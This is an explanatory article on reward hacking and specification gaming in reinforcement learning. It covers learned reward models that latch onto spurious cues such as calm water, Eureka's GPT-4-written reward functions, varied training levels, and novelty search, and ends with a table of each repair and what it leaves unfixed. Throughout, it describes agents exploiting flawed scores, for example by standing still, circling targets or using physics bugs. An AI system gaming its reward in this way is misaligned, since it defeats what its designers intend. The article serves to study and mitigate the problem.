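In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied reward models that learn the wrong feature. They used recorded behaviour, so the agent couldn't produce new examples while the reward model was learning.

In three of the six grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stays there, calm water is a good sign that it has arrived. A reward model can therefore learn to reward calm water, and an agent trained on that reward can collect it by standing still anywhere.

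This turns a cue in the observation into a gap in the score. The original task rewarded reaching the goal, and the agent was trained and tested in the same environment. But the learned reward was wrong, so even a policy that maximised it perfectly would fail.

The other tasks use position or colour as the cue. For example, the goal is in its usual place or the key has its usual colour in 90% of the training environments, but this can change in testing.

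Chen and colleagues also proposed a method for choosing more informative comparisons. It keeps the recordings in a ranked list and finds each new recording's place with a few comparisons. In a list of 64, about six comparisons are enough, because each one halves the remaining places. The position shows how the new recording compares with all 64. The method also picks recordings whose rank should most reduce uncertainty about the reward.

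The table shows the average true reward of the trained agents over five runs, with the standard deviation.

| Task | Cue | Standard comparisons | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Calm water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Lava, goal can move | Usual position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
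| Fetch a key | Usual colour | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
| Go to a door | Usual position | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |

Results in the lava task varied widely because the standard method failed completely in some runs, when the reward model learned the cue instead of the goal. The ranked list reduced these failures, but every method did badly on the door task. Each task had only five runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence for their method as not particularly strong. They also kept errors in the comparisons rare. Errors could do more damage in a ranked list, because one wrong answer can misplace a recording relative to many others.

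Including 10% exceptions did not reliably prevent the problem in the position and colour tasks, although including 2% had helped greatly in CoinRun. A reward model can misjudge a few unusual recordings and still predict most comparisons correctly.

### Newer ways to write and correct a reward

Asking people which clip is better also forces them to combine everything they care about into one answer, even when one robot folds a shirt faster and another folds it more neatly. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets people name their own criteria in ordinary language and judge behaviour on each. This should make it clearer why someone prefers a clip, though people still can't judge a quality the recording doesn't show.

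*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes keeping the designer's written reward and learning a correction to it from comparisons made by people. If the written reward is mostly right, people only have to supply what is missing.

Language models can also write the reward. Eureka, a system that Nvidia and university researchers presented in 2023, prompts GPT-4 to write reward functions as code, trains a policy on each, and gives the model the results so it can improve them. Its developers reported that these rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

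Eureka still needs a separate task score to decide which reward function worked best. If that score counts a somersault as walking, Eureka will keep a reward function that produces somersaults. A language model may encode the fact that people who ask for walking don't want somersaults, which could help it write a sensible reward. But Eureka selects only by the task score, so it can discard a sensible reward in favour of one that scores higher by producing unwanted behaviour.

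### Varying what the agent sees

All these methods change the reward, so none of them can separate two policies that behave identically in training, like the pair in CoinRun. Varying the training levels can separate such policies by making them behave differently.

In the earlier example with two weights, one extra level was enough. In the larger linear model that Song and colleagues studied, the agent receives 100 stable numbers and 1,000 level-specific ones, so it has 1,100 weights for each action. Each level places 100 conditions on those weights, one for each number in the underlying state. By this rough count, eleven random levels are just enough, in principle, to rule out every policy except the right one. Deep networks need more because they can memorise many levels separately.

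Training also needs enough levels to make it unlikely that an irrelevant detail matches the correct route on all of them by chance. Suppose the correct route is left or right at random, and each level has 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no details, such as whether there is a cloud in a certain place. A particular detail has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the route on all ten training levels. But with 1,000 details, there is a 62% chance that at least one does, and the agent can use it as a cue. With 20 levels, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

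This calculation assumes that every detail varies independently of the right route. If one doesn't, adding levels won't help. In CoinRun the coin was always at the right-hand end, so more levels would not have separated the two unless someone had also thought to move the coin.

A designer also has to decide what not to vary. Showing random oxygen levels in Seaquest, for example, would take away information that the agent needs. The designer can't leave this decision to the search, because the right choice depends on the intended goal. Hiding a cue, as Song and colleagues did with the Sonic scoreboard, also requires deciding whether the agent needs it.

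Variation can also disrupt some exploits that rely on faults. Sticky actions defeated long memorised sequences, and they might also disrupt the million-point Q\*bert bug, which seems to need exact timing. Testing Thompson's circuits on several chips at different temperatures would have selected against circuits that depended on one chip. But variation doesn't help when every version of the environment has the same fault. Sims's swimming creatures could gain free energy by twitching in any randomly chosen pool, because the same faulty calculation moved them in every pool.

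Training on varied levels doesn't fix a flawed score either. If targets reappear on every racetrack, a boat trained on many tracks may become better at finding places to circle and hit them repeatedly.

### Selecting for new behaviour

A search can also fail because the score leads it towards a dead end. *Novelty search*, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, ignores the score during selection and favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. The designer chooses how to describe behaviour. If b is the behaviour of a candidate, its novelty is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of past behaviours:

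novelty(b) = (1/k) · Σ distance(b, bᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours

With k = 2, a robot that stops 1 and 2 metres from the two nearest earlier stopping points has a novelty of 1.5. A robot that stops 6 and 8 metres from the two nearest has a novelty of 7 and is more likely to become a parent, even if it is farther from the goal.

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to guide a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the search scored each robot by how close it finished to the exit. The maze had dead ends near the exit, and the correct route first led away from it, so a robot that started on the correct route scored worse than one stuck in a dead end.

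| Selection rule | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty of the final position | 39 of 40 |

Selecting parents by the distance score did no better than choosing them at random. Novelty search succeeded because stopping in a dead end was no longer new once many robots had done it. Selection then favoured robots that went elsewhere, and some of those eventually reached the exit.

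A robot could get the top score only by reaching the exit, so the best policy was the intended one, unlike in CoastRunners. But the search couldn't reach that policy by small improvements. A similar problem occurred in Seaquest, where the submarine stayed at the bottom and fired.

Novelty search works well in the maze partly because a robot's final position describes its behaviour well. The robot can stop in a limited number of places, and one of them is the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could find endless new positions outside, and novelty search rarely solved the maze. A complicated game allows far more distinct behaviours, most of them useless. In novelty search, the designer's choice of description matters as the choice of score does in other methods, and it can also leave out what is important.

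Selecting for novelty doesn't prevent exploits either. A creature thrown into the air by a collision bug ends up somewhere new, so novelty search may well keep it. Someone still has to recognise which new behaviours serve the goal. MAP-Elites, the method that found the elbow-walking gait, is a compromise between selecting for novelty and selecting by score. It still chooses by score within each type of behaviour, and that score can omit part of what the designers want.

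The table matches each repair to the route it addresses.

| Repair | Route it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | A gap in the score caused by added bonuses | An original reward that is wrong |
| Inverse reward design | A gap in the score that appears only in new conditions | A loophole already present in the conditions the designer had in mind |
| Human comparisons | A gap in the score, or exploitation of a fault that judges can see | Anything the judges can't see |
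| More informative comparisons | A cue that a reward model could learn | Cues that no recorded behaviour contradicts |
| Rewards written by language models | A gap in a hand-written reward | Gaps in the task score that selects among the rewards |
| Varied environments | A cue in the observation, and faults that need exact conditions | Cues that nobody varied, gaps in the score, and faults in every version |
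| Novelty search | None of the three directly; it helps a search stuck in a routine | Exploits, which can also count as new behaviour |
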